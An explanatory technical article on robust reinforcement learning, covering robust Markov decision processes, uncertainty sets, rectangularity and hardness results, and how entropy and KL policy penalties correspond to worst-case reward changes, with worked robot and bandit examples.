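# Robust reinforcement learning: what theory says about the methods used in practice

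## The worst-case problem that robust reinforcement learning tries to solve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. In robust reinforcement learning, what the program has learned should also keep working when the world differs from the one it practised in. The standard example is robotics, where engineers often train a robot's controller in a simulator because practice on the real machine is slow and breaks things. Every simulator gets some of the physics wrong, which can make the controller fail on the real robot. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also lists noise, errors in estimated models and deliberate attacks as causes of failure.

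The theory and practice of robust reinforcement learning developed largely separately. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the mathematical study of sequential decisions under uncertain dynamics back to at least 1973. Many of the methods now in use came from elsewhere, including a bonus for acting unpredictably, a trained opponent that pushes the robot, and a simulator whose physics change at random between runs. Practitioners mostly kept these methods because they worked, and theorems came later. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) remarks that a vast literature covers how training with penalties and bonuses on the policy works, but few researchers have asked why the results withstand disturbance. Answering that question requires an exact definition of what it means to withstand disturbance.

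### The decision model

A walking robot at the edge of a polished floor can cut straight across or take a longer route over carpet. Its controller learned to walk in a simulator whose floor has more friction than the real one.

The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines its parts in the standard way. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position, posture and speed. An *action* is something the robot can choose to do, such as send a command to its motors. A *reward* is the number it receives at each step. The *dynamics*, also called the transition kernel, give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, once the current state and action are known, nothing earlier changes these probabilities.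 Friction affects only the dynamics in this model. On a slicker floor, the same motor command is more likely to lead to the state "fallen".

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each history of states and actions if the policy has memory. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the *return* is their sum with later rewards counting for less:

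$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The *value function* $v(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward, and it lets an algorithm compare actions by looking a single step ahead. If $P$ denotes the dynamics, the Bellman update, named after Richard Bellman, replaces a guess at the best achievable value with a better one:

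$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

Each sweep of this update over all the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps reduce it to less than a hundredth of its initial size. The optimal values are the ones that the update leaves unchanged. An optimal policy takes the maximizing action in each state, so it needs no memory or randomness.

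### Planning for the worst model in a set

All of this assumes that $P$ is correct, but in practice $P$ is an estimate or a simulator, called the *nominal model* in robust control. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warned in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are known only roughly in many applications. For example, a policy that is optimal on the simulated floor can perform poorly on a slightly slicker one.

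The robust formulation replaces the single model with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of dynamics against which the policy should be safe. (The set may cover rewards too.) For the robot it might hold the dynamics that result from every friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.7. A policy's score is then its return under whichever member of the set treats it worst, and the goal is the policy with the best such score:

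$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R(\pi, P)$$

Here $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. An MDP with this objective is a *robust MDP*. Researchers often read the formula as a game between the policy's designer and an imagined *adversary*. The order of play matters because the designer commits to a policy first, and the adversary then picks the dynamics knowing that policy. The set of possible dynamics fully determines what "robust" means. If it contains only the nominal model, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, but if it includes wildly unrealistic physics, the best policy may be to stand still.

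Solving the game looks daunting, because each policy has its own worst model. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report that appeared as a journal article in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that for suitable sets the problem yields to an update almost like Bellman's. Write $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for the next-state distributions that the set allows after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman update is

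$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} p(s') \big[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \big]$$

The only change is the inner minimum. Before comparing the actions, the algorithm evaluates each one under the least favourable distribution in the set. The error still shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per sweep, so a robust calculation needs no more sweeps than an ordinary one, although each sweep takes more computation.

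### One update by hand

Suppose that the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$ and the move itself earns no reward. In the simulator, the robot crosses the polished floor with probability 0.9 and reaches a workstation where it receives a reward of 1 per step from then on, so that state is worth 10. With probability 0.1 it falls and receives nothing more, so that state is worth 0. The carpet always leads to a slower workstation where the robot receives 0.8 per step, so that state is worth 8.

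Under the nominal model, crossing is worth $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0) = 8.1$ and the carpet is worth $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, so the robot should cross. Now suppose the uncertainty set allows up to 0.2 of probability to move from one outcome of crossing to the other. The adversary shifts all 0.2 toward falling, which lowers the probability of success to 0.7 and the value of crossing to $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 10 = 6.3$. The carpet is still worth 7.2, so the robot should now take the carpet. The two routes tie when the allowed shift is 0.1.

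The best choice in this example depends heavily on where the designer places the uncertainty. If the same 0.2 of probability can also shift to a fall on the carpet, the carpet's value drops to $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 8 = 5.76$ and crossing is again the better choice.

| Uncertainty set | Cross the floor | Take the carpet | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 8.1 | 7.2 | Cross |
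| Up to 0.2 may move, floor only | 6.3 | 7.2 | Carpet |
| Up to 0.2 may move, both routes | 6.3 | 5.76 | Cross |

Where would a figure like 0.2 come from? Iyengar derives it from data. One natural set contains every distribution $p$ whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the observed frequencies $\hat p$,

$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')},$$

is at most some radius $t$. A large-sample formula ties that radius to the number of trials and to the confidence that the set contains the truth. For the crossing, the worst case of 0.7 and 0.3 sits at a divergence of about 0.154 from the nominal 0.9 and 0.1. By Iyengar's formula that is the 95 percent radius after only about a dozen trials. The tipping point, 0.8 and 0.2, sits at about 0.044, which corresponds to some 43 trials. A designer who has watched the robot cross 100 times with ten falls can therefore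 send it over the floor and still be planning for the worst case at 95 percent confidence.

### Rectangularity

The robust update computes the minimum separately for every state and action. This assumes that the adversary's choice of distribution in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere, a property of the set called *rectangularity*. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, distinguishes two common forms. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary can choose freely for each pair of state and action. In an $s$-rectangular set, it can choose freely for each state but must choose the distributions for all the actions in that state together.

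Iyengar's proof uses the assumption to split the worst case over an entire future into a worst case over the next step and a worst case over everything after it. The split is valid if the adversary's choice now doesn't limit its choices later. Otherwise, the one-step update may combine pieces from different members of the set into a "worst case" that matches no single member.

A rectangular uncertainty set lets each patch of a polished floor have its own worst-case friction. But friction doesn't vary independently from patch to patch. One coefficient applies to the whole floor, so if the near edge is slick, the middle is too. Treating the patches as independent simplifies the mathematics but makes the resulting policy more cautious.

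The form of the set also determines what kind of policy suffices. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, as Pérez recounts, some policy without memory or randomness is optimal. Under $s$-rectangularity, the best policy may have to randomize, but it doesn't need memory if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Grand-Clément gives a small example in which the set is not convex and memory helps. There are two actions and two candidate dynamics. Under one, the first action always leads to a state with reward 1 and the second to a state with reward 0; under the other, the roles are reversed. Either way, the next step returns to the start. The best policy without memory chooses each action with probability 1/2 on every visit, for a worst-case return of about 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With memory, the agent can choose randomly on the first visit, infer the dynamics from the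 outcome, and choose the rewarding action from then on, which raises the worst-case return to about 4.29. Adding the mixtures to the set removes this advantage, because the adversary can choose the equal mixture, under which the first outcome carries no information about the next.

Without rectangularity, the robust problem is also computationally hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that it is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as instances grow. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives this hardness as the reason rectangularity is such a common assumption.

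Even evaluating a single fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and coauthors, builds a robust MDP from a network with $n$ nodes. The nodes are the states, the policy has no choices to make, and the only reward is 1 for each visit to the starting node. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along the links to keep the walker away from the start for as long as possible. The probabilities on the links into each node must sum to one, as must those on the links out of it, which caps the average time between visits to the start at $n$ steps. The adversary does best if every trip back to the start takes exactly $n$ steps, which is possible only if the network has a tour that passes through every node once. An algorithm that could always compute the worst-case return could therefore also decide whether such a tour exists, which is a classic NP-hard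 problem. Rectangularity rules out constraints like the one on arrivals, which tie the probabilities at different states together.

*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best policy can be NP-hard even with only two candidate dynamics, if the policy may use neither randomness nor any memory beyond the current state and time. If randomness is allowed, the objective can still have local optima that are worse than the best policy, where a search that improves the policy by small steps gets stuck.

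### What the inner minimum costs

Rectangularity makes the problem manageable, within limits. For uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities, Pérez proves that under $(s,a)$-rectangularity a given policy can be evaluated in polynomial time, and the best policy can be found in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. An algorithm that remained polynomial with the discount factor as part of the input would also solve parity games in polynomial time. These are two-player games on graphs, and their complexity has been an open question for decades.

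The cost of each update is a separate matter, and the literature seems to disagree about it. An ordinary update takes one weighted sum over the possible next states. A robust update solves a small optimization problem for every state and action, in every sweep. For KL sets that problem collapses to a search over a single number $\beta$, as Iyengar shows:

$$\min_{p:\, D(p \| \hat p) \le t} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \;=\; \max_{\beta \ge 0} \Big\{ -\beta t - \beta \log \sum_{s'} \hat p(s')\, e^{-v(s')/\beta} \Big\}$$

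Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, relied on this kind of shortcut to conclude that robustness requires practically no extra computation. But Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, wrote that uncertain transitions significantly increase the computation required and severely limit the size of problem that robust methods can handle.

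Part of the difference comes from the set. A limit on the total amount of probability moved, as in the robot example, needs its own algorithm. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) reduced the time for such an update to nearly linear in the size of the problem. For $s$-rectangular sets, the algorithm must also find the best random mixture of actions against the adversary's joint choice. The same three researchers were still working on a general and efficient treatment in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

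Most of the difficulty probably comes from the information available to the algorithm. All these results concern finite tables, in which the computer can list every next state with its nominal probability and current value. A simulated walking robot has a continuum of states, and its learning algorithm sees only one next state at a time, sampled from the nominal simulator, with no list of alternatives to re-weight. Derman and colleagues identify the nested maximum and minimum as the obstacle to scaling. Most of the methods collected in *RobustRLlib* omit the exact inner minimum and use other techniques intended to provide robustness, including trained adversaries, randomized physics, altered data and policy smoothing. Replacing the minimum with a penalty is another way to make the update faster.

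### Four things a theorem can show

Researchers have proved theorems about how the substitutes relate to the max-min problem. These theorems establish quite different things, and none implies the rest. For example, training may never find the best policy for an objective, even if that objective matches the worst case exactly. A policy that solves the worst-case problem perfectly may still perform badly if the real floor is slicker than any in the set.

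An *equivalence* result shows that a method's objective equals a robust objective for an explicit uncertainty set. In the robot example, the worst-case value of crossing is the nominal value, 8.1, minus a penalty of $0.9 \times 0.2 \times (10 - 0) = 1.8$. A program that subtracts this penalty gets 6.3 without simulating an adversary. Derman and colleagues prove equalities of this type for whole classes of penalties, but they leave the user to judge whether the uncertainty set is relevant. They find, for example, that a penalty on the policy alone corresponds to uncertainty about rewards and does not protect against changed dynamics.

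A *bound* shows only that the objective never exceeds the worst-case return, perhaps after some rescaling. That is enough for a safety guarantee, but it may still lead to the wrong choice. If the adversary can move only 0.05 of the crossing's probability, the true worst case is 7.65, which is better than the carpet's 7.2. A method that subtracts 1.0 as a safety margin scores the crossing at 7.1, which is a valid lower bound, but it then sends the robot over the carpet.

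*Convergence* concerns whether the algorithm reaches the optimum, given the right objective. Robust value iteration, which repeats the robust Bellman update until the values settle, does so for finite tables if the uncertainty set is rectangular and the inner minima are computed accurately. Policy search by small steps has no such guarantee in general, as Li's local optima show, and neural networks add further difficulties.

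*Transfer* concerns whether the guarantee computed in the model still holds in the real environment, or when the algorithm has only limited data. Grand-Clément states the simplest version. If the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics with probability at least 95 percent, then with at least that probability the robust policy's real return is no less than its computed worst case. The guarantee therefore depends on how likely the set is to contain the true dynamics. Suppose the adversary may move 0.2 of the probability, but the real floor makes the robot fall four times in ten. Crossing then has an expected return of 5.4, well below the computed worst case of 6.3. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the real dynamics lie outside the set.

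## Why an entropy or KL penalty protects against changed rewards

Many reinforcement learning methods add a policy regularizer to the training objective, a term that depends only on how the policy divides its choices among actions. Researchers introduced these terms mainly to encourage exploration and keep training stable, but they also give an exact guarantee against changed rewards. A policy that maximizes reward plus such a term also achieves the best possible worst-case reward when an adversary can change the rewards within certain limits. The derivation is short, and a problem with two actions shows how much protection the guarantee gives.

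### The entropy bonus and the KL penalty

Soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and coauthors published in 2018, is a widely used algorithm for maximum entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL). It trains an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates their value. Its objective includes a bonus for the *entropy* of the policy in each state,

$$H(\pi_s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

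where $\pi_s$ stands for the action probabilities in state $s$. Entropy is zero for a policy that always takes the same action. It is largest for one that chooses uniformly, where it equals the logarithm of the number of actions. The algorithm maximizes the expected discounted sum of $r(s,a) + \alpha H(\pi_s)$, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. With finitely many actions, the best policy chooses each one with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and continuing from there, future bonuses included.

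Trust-region methods keep each new policy close to the current one, so that one bad batch of data cannot ruin it. In their penalty form, they subtract $\alpha D(\pi_s \| \pi_0)$ from the reward, where $D$ is the KL divergence introduced earlier, here between the policy's action probabilities and those of a reference policy $\pi_0$. If the reference chooses uniformly among $n$ actions, the divergence equals $\log n - H(\pi_s)$. Penalizing divergence from a uniform policy is therefore the same as rewarding entropy, apart from the constant $\log n$, which determines which rewards the guarantee covers.

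### From a reward set to a penalty and back

Suppose that the dynamics stay at their nominal values and the adversary changes only the rewards. In state $s$ it adds an amount $x(a)$ to the reward of each action, and it must pick the list of amounts $x$ from a set $\mathcal{R}_s$. The *support function* of that set is

$$\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(y) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{R}_s} \sum_a x(a)\, y(a).$$

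It measures how far the set extends in the direction $y$. Minimizing a sum is the same as maximizing its negative, so the worst expected reward in the state is

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{R}_s} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[r(s,a) + x(a)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) - \sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s).$$

The adversary's choice has no effect on which states the policy visits. It can therefore do its worst in every state at once, and the policy's worst-case value satisfies

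$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big] - \sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s),$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal dynamics. This is the ordinary equation for a policy's value with a penalty $\Omega(\pi_s) = \sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s)$ subtracted. It is the content of Theorem 1 of Derman and colleagues, which first appeared in a conference paper by Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. The penalty is always convex, because it is a maximum of linear functions. If $\mathcal{R}_s$ is a ball of radius $\rho$, for instance, the penalty is $\rho$ times the length of the vector of action probabilities, which is smallest for a uniform policy.

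The argument also runs backwards, from a penalty to a set. Given a convex penalty $\Omega$, define its *conjugate* as

$$\Omega^*(y) = \max_{\pi_s} \Big\{ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, y(a) - \Omega(\pi_s) \Big\}.$$

For the penalties in use, taking the conjugate twice returns the original function, so $\Omega(\pi_s)$ is the maximum over $y$ of $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, y(a) - \Omega^*(y)$. Adding a constant to every entry of $y$ adds the same constant to $\Omega^*(y)$, since probabilities sum to one. We can therefore absorb the term $\Omega^*(y)$ into $y$ itself, which leaves

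$$\Omega(\pi_s) = \max_{y:\, \Omega^*(y) \le 0} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, y(a).$$

Here $y(a)$ is the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward of action $a$, and the penalty is the largest expected cut. For the KL penalty, the condition $\Omega^*(y) \le 0$ becomes

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(y(a)/\alpha\big) \le 1,$$

which is the set that Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive. For the entropy bonus, the same condition holds without the factor $\pi_0$.

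Under the KL penalty, the adversary's best cut to the reward against a given policy is $\alpha \log(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_0(a \mid s))$. This lowers the reward for actions that the policy favours more than the reference does, and raises it for actions that the policy favours less. If the policy equals the reference, the cut is zero everywhere. A trust-region method whose reference follows the policy therefore has almost no protection of this kind once training settles, so lasting protection requires a fixed reference.

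### A bandit with two arms

A *bandit* is a decision problem with a single state, in which each action is an "arm" with its own reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) illustrates the duality on a bandit whose two arms give rewards of 2 and 1, and *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) returns to the example. With an entropy weight of 1, the best policy chooses arm 1 with probability $e^2/(e^2+e) = 0.731$ and arm 2 with probability 0.269. Its expected reward is 1.731 and its entropy is 0.582, so its MaxEnt value, the sum of the two, is 2.313.

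Now let an adversary replace the rewards $r$ with rewards $r'$ that satisfy

$$\exp\big(r(1) - r'(1)\big) + \exp\big(r(2) - r'(2)\big) \le 2.$$

This is the constraint that defines the KL set for a uniform reference, with both sides multiplied by 2. The unchanged rewards satisfy it with equality, because each term is then 1. The most damaging choice against a policy $\pi$ is $r'(a) = r(a) - \log(2\pi(a))$. Against the MaxEnt policy, it cuts arm 1's reward from 2 to 1.620 and raises arm 2's from 1 to 1.620. Both arms now give the same reward, so no policy can guarantee more than 1.620, and the MaxEnt policy guarantees exactly that. Always choosing arm 1 guarantees only 1.307, because the adversary can cut that arm's reward by almost $\log 2 = 0.693$ if it raises the unused arm's reward enough. The protection lowers the return when the rewards are unchanged, from 2 to 1.731.

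This set is narrower than the word "robust" suggests. To lower one arm's reward, the adversary has to raise the other's, and the average of the two cannot fall below its original 1.5. If both rewards fall by 0.2, the sum of exponentials is 2.44, which is above the limit, and the MaxEnt policy earns 1.531, less than the guaranteed 1.620. Raising the limit to 2.44 includes this case but lowers the guarantee to 1.420. For a general limit $B$, the worst case of any policy is its expected reward plus its entropy minus $\log B$. Since $\log B$ is the same for all policies, the MaxEnt policy has the best worst case at every limit.

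The entropy weight does change the policy. A weight of $\alpha$ divides each of the adversary's cuts by $\alpha$ inside the exponential, so at a limit of 2 the adversary can cut a single arm's reward by at most $\alpha \log 2$. This maximum is 0.693 at a weight of 1 and 0.139 at a weight of 0.2. The weight therefore has to be of the same order as the reward errors the designer wants to protect against.

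### Testing the theorem on the bandit

Theorem 4.1 of Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper assumes finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability. It asserts that for some constant $\epsilon > 0$, the MaxEnt objective with weight 1 equals the policy's worst-case return over all rewards $r'$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \sum_a \exp\big(r(s_t,a) - r'(s_t,a)\big)\Big] \le \epsilon.$$

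(The paper writes the inner sum as an integral to cover continuous actions.) In the bandit, $\epsilon$ is the logarithm of the limit. At a limit of 2, the worst case is 1.620 and the MaxEnt value is 2.313, so the two sides differ by $\log 2$. They are equal only at a limit of 1, where $\epsilon$ is zero. The proof drops the constant $-\epsilon$ when it turns the constraint into a penalty. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) states the equality with $\epsilon$ subtracted, which matches the bandit. Omitting the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

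The limit affects what the guarantee means. At a limit of 1, each exponential must be below 1, so every permitted reward is higher than the original on both arms. The set therefore excludes the unchanged reward, and the worst case of 2.313 covers only rewards that have increased on both arms. The 2019 paper uses exactly this set, which consists of the rewards $r - \log q$ for every policy $q$.

If we measure the penalty as KL divergence from a uniform policy, the set of rewards to which MaxEnt RL is robust includes the reward it trains on and grows with the penalty's weight. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that plots of such sets using entropy instead led to the odd conclusions that MaxEnt RL is not robust to its own training reward and that a larger weight can shrink the set.

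| Source | Limit on the adversary, applied to the bandit | Worst case of the MaxEnt policy | Is the original reward allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and Levine (2019) | Sum of exponentials equal to 1 | 2.313 | No |
| Eysenbach and Levine (2021) | Sum of exponentials at most $e^\epsilon$ | $2.313 - \epsilon$ | If $\epsilon \ge 0.693$ |
| Husain and colleagues (2021) | Any reward, at a price | 1.620 | Yes, at no cost |
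| Brekelmans and colleagues (2022) | Sum of exponentials at most 2 | 1.620 | Yes |

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, replace the hard limit on the adversary with a penalty for departing from the original reward. Their duality result covers any concave function of how often the policy visits each state and action, which includes imitation learning, where there is no given reward. They also prove that the regularized policy is optimal without regularization for the worst-case reward. This result is weaker than it seems because, with an entropy bonus, the worst-case reward can take the form $V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$ for some function $V$ of the state. Every policy has the same return under such a reward, so every policy is optimal. The two arms that both give a reward of 1.620 are the simplest case.

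Brekelmans and colleagues show the same levelling in a small grid world, where the agent gains 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water, until the agent has no reason to prefer any direction.

In longer tasks, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty differ by $\alpha \log n$ at every step. If all policies run for the same number of steps, or have the same discounting and no early endings, these differences add up to the same total for each policy, so both objectives rank the policies in the same order. If a policy can end an episode early, its total is smaller, and the two objectives may favour different policies.

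### When the set depends on the policy

Derman and colleagues give a different set of allowed reward changes for each common penalty. Each set lets the adversary add to each action's reward any amount within an interval that depends on the policy's probabilities. With a penalty weight of 1, the sets are as follows.

| Penalty | Formula | Amount added to the reward of action $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Shannon entropy | $\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$ | At least $\log(1/\pi(a))$ |
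| KL divergence from $\pi_0$ | $\sum_a \pi(a)\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ | At least $\log(\pi_0(a)/\pi(a))$ |
| Negative Tsallis entropy | $\tfrac12\big(\sum_a \pi(a)^2 - 1\big)$ | At least $(1-\pi(a))/2$ |

Tsallis entropy also favours spreading the choices, but a policy that maximizes reward plus Tsallis entropy can give a poor action a probability of exactly zero. In the bandit, the objective for choosing arm 1 with probability $p$ is $1 + 2p - p^2$, which is largest at $p = 1$, so the optimal policy always chooses arm 1.

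The adversary always picks the lower end of each interval, and averaging those ends over the policy gives the negative of the penalty. The intervals have to depend on the policy, because with fixed intervals the adversary would lower each action's reward by a fixed amount. The penalty would then be linear in the probabilities, and some deterministic policy would be optimal again.

A set that changes with the policy supports a weaker claim than a fixed one. The adversary faces different limits for different policies, so a higher score may reflect a more restricted adversary rather than a safer policy. Proving that a penalized objective equals a worst case over such a set also shows very little by itself. This equality holds for *any* penalty, because for each policy we can choose the set that contains only the original reward minus the penalty.

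For entropy and KL, the sum-of-exponentials condition avoids the problem when it applies separately in each state, because it then defines one set of rewards for all policies. The MaxEnt policy solves a max-min problem over that set. The condition links the rewards of all the actions in a state, so the set is $s$-rectangular, which is consistent with the best policy being randomized. The intervals of Derman and colleagues form a box inside this set, with the worst reward at its corner.

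The set in Eysenbach and Levine's Theorem 4.1 also depends on the policy, in this case because its limit applies to an average over the states the policy visits. The adversary can therefore look at the policy first and concentrate its changes where they hurt most. The guarantee for the finished policy is valid in either version, but to use it, a designer must check whether the reward errors they expect fall inside that policy's set.

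### Experiments with changed rewards

Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym. They compared soft actor-critic with SVG-0, an ordinary policy-gradient method, and with fictitious play, which trains against an adversarially chosen reward at each value update. Soft actor-critic and SVG-0 both earned high returns on the original reward. Only soft actor-critic did well under the worst reward in the theorem's set.

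That worst reward has the formula $r - \log \pi$, and its average is the policy's return plus its entropy. Soft actor-critic therefore trained on something close to the test score, while SVG-0 trained on the ordinary return. The match is inexact because the paper gives the entropy weight in training as 1/5, while the scoring formula has a weight of 1. Fictitious play also trained against adversarial rewards, but with less success. The experiment confirms that soft actor-critic optimizes its own objective on realistic tasks, but it is poor evidence about other kinds of reward errors.

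An appendix to the same paper reports a more demanding test on ten five-armed bandits. Each bandit has five randomly drawn reward functions, and the goal is a policy that does well under the worst of them. The method searches for a training reward whose MaxEnt set contains all five and gives the highest guaranteed value. The resulting policies reached on average 0.91 of the best achievable worst-case value. A policy trained on the lowest of the five rewards for each arm reached 0.56, and choosing arms uniformly at random reached 0.60. In this approach, the designer first specifies the rewards to guard against and then fits the bonus to them, which requires solving an extra optimization problem.

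Husain and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on an altered reward and tested it on the true one. In Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pendulum upright, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they added about 3 to every reward of zero or less. In both tasks, some entropy bonus worked better than none, but a weight of 1 in Pendulum or 2.5 in HalfCheetah was too high and hurt performance.

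The theorem does not explain the improvement well. Pendulum's reward depends almost entirely on the pendulum's angle and speed, so in the affected states the true reward is lower by about 5 whatever the agent does. Using a set of rewards large enough to include that change lowers the guarantee by about 5 per step. Better exploration during training may account for part of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that many rewards in a typical set differ only in ways that don't change the ranking of policies. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each move from $s$ to $s'$ preserves the ranking, because over a whole run the additions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state. An adversary that learns from noisy samples can waste updates on such changes. Liu and colleagues keep one reward from each family of equivalent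 rewards and prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, given a convention that removes the starting term, so any benefit must come from easier optimization.

The algorithm learns $\Phi$ with a neural network and subtracts the corresponding term from the reward. It then updates the policy with proximal policy optimization, a common training method, plus an entropy or KL term. Across eight tasks, the average return under the original reward rose by 17.6 percent with the entropy term and by 39.0 percent with the KL term. The largest gain was in HalfCheetah with the KL term, from 1,583 to 3,288.

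These figures measure performance without any reward error. To test robustness, the experimenters trained walking robots on rewards with random shifts that could reward moving backward, and then scored them on the true reward. On the simulated walker Walker2d, with the entropy term and a shift of size 3, the new method scored −188, down from 3,386 without the shift, and the baseline scored −260, down from 2,862. Neither policy could still do the task, and the entropy bonus gave no useful protection against an error of that size.

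### Why the result does not cover changed dynamics

The derivation relied on two facts about reward changes: they do not alter which states the policy visits, and the loss they cause in a state depends only on the policy's action probabilities there. Neither is true if the adversary changes the dynamics.

In the earlier example of the robot at the polished floor, always crossing and always taking the carpet both have zero entropy, so they get the same entropy bonus. Worst-case dynamics lower the value of crossing from 8.1 to 6.3 but leave the value of the carpet at 7.2. With an entropy weight of 1 on this single choice, the MaxEnt policy for the nominal values crosses 71 percent of the time. Its worst-case value is 6.56, slightly better than always crossing but well below always taking the carpet. If the reward at the workstation beyond the floor were doubled, a fall would lose twice as much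 reward, but the entropy of every policy would stay the same.

A penalty that reproduces worst-case dynamics must therefore also depend on the value function, as Derman and colleagues show. Eysenbach and Levine prove a separate theorem about dynamics for the plain entropy bonus, but it gives only a lower bound and requires training on a different reward.

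## Whether an entropy bonus protects against changed dynamics

Policies trained with an entropy bonus often keep working after physical changes that were absent from training. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal across an empty table, then put an obstacle in the way. A policy trained with almost no bonus always used the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle, while the MaxEnt policy, trained with a larger bonus, used many routes and often got the puck around it.

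An obstacle changes the dynamics because it changes where the puck goes. The relevant guarantee is therefore the paper's separate theorem about dynamics, which holds for an unusual set of changes.

### The theorem

The setting is an episode of $T$ steps with no discounting and a reward $r$ that is always positive. Write $P_0$ for the nominal dynamics and $P$ for the adversary's. To do well on $r$ under changed dynamics, the policy trains on a *pessimistic* reward:

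$$\bar r(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + H\big[P_0(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The logarithm heavily penalizes policies that risk a near-zero reward. The second term, the entropy of the next state, rewards the policy for reaching places where the outcome is already random, which an adversary should find harder to exploit. If the noise is the same everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can drop it.

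The distance between the two dynamics, along a run that visits states $s_1,\dots,s_T$, is

$$d(P_0,P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_{a}\sum_{s'} \frac{P_0(s' \mid s_t,a)}{P(s' \mid s_t,a)},$$

with integrals in place of sums for continuous problems. A ratio is large where the adversary makes a likely transition unlikely. The uncertainty set contains all dynamics whose average distance, over runs of the policy under $P_0$, is at most a budget $\epsilon$. As in the reward theorem, the limit applies only on average.

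Theorem 4.2 asserts that for some budget larger than the policy's entropy,

$$\min_{P} J(\pi; P, r) \;\ge\; \exp\big(J(\pi; P_0, \bar r) + \log T\big).$$

Here $J$ is the MaxEnt objective with an entropy weight of 1. In Corollary 4.2.1, the left side is the return without the entropy term, and the adversary can also change the rewards, within the set from Theorem 4.1.

Lemma 4.3 concerns the size of the budget when the actions are discrete:

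$$\epsilon = T\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(s' \mid s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] \;\ge\; T\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_s)\big]$$

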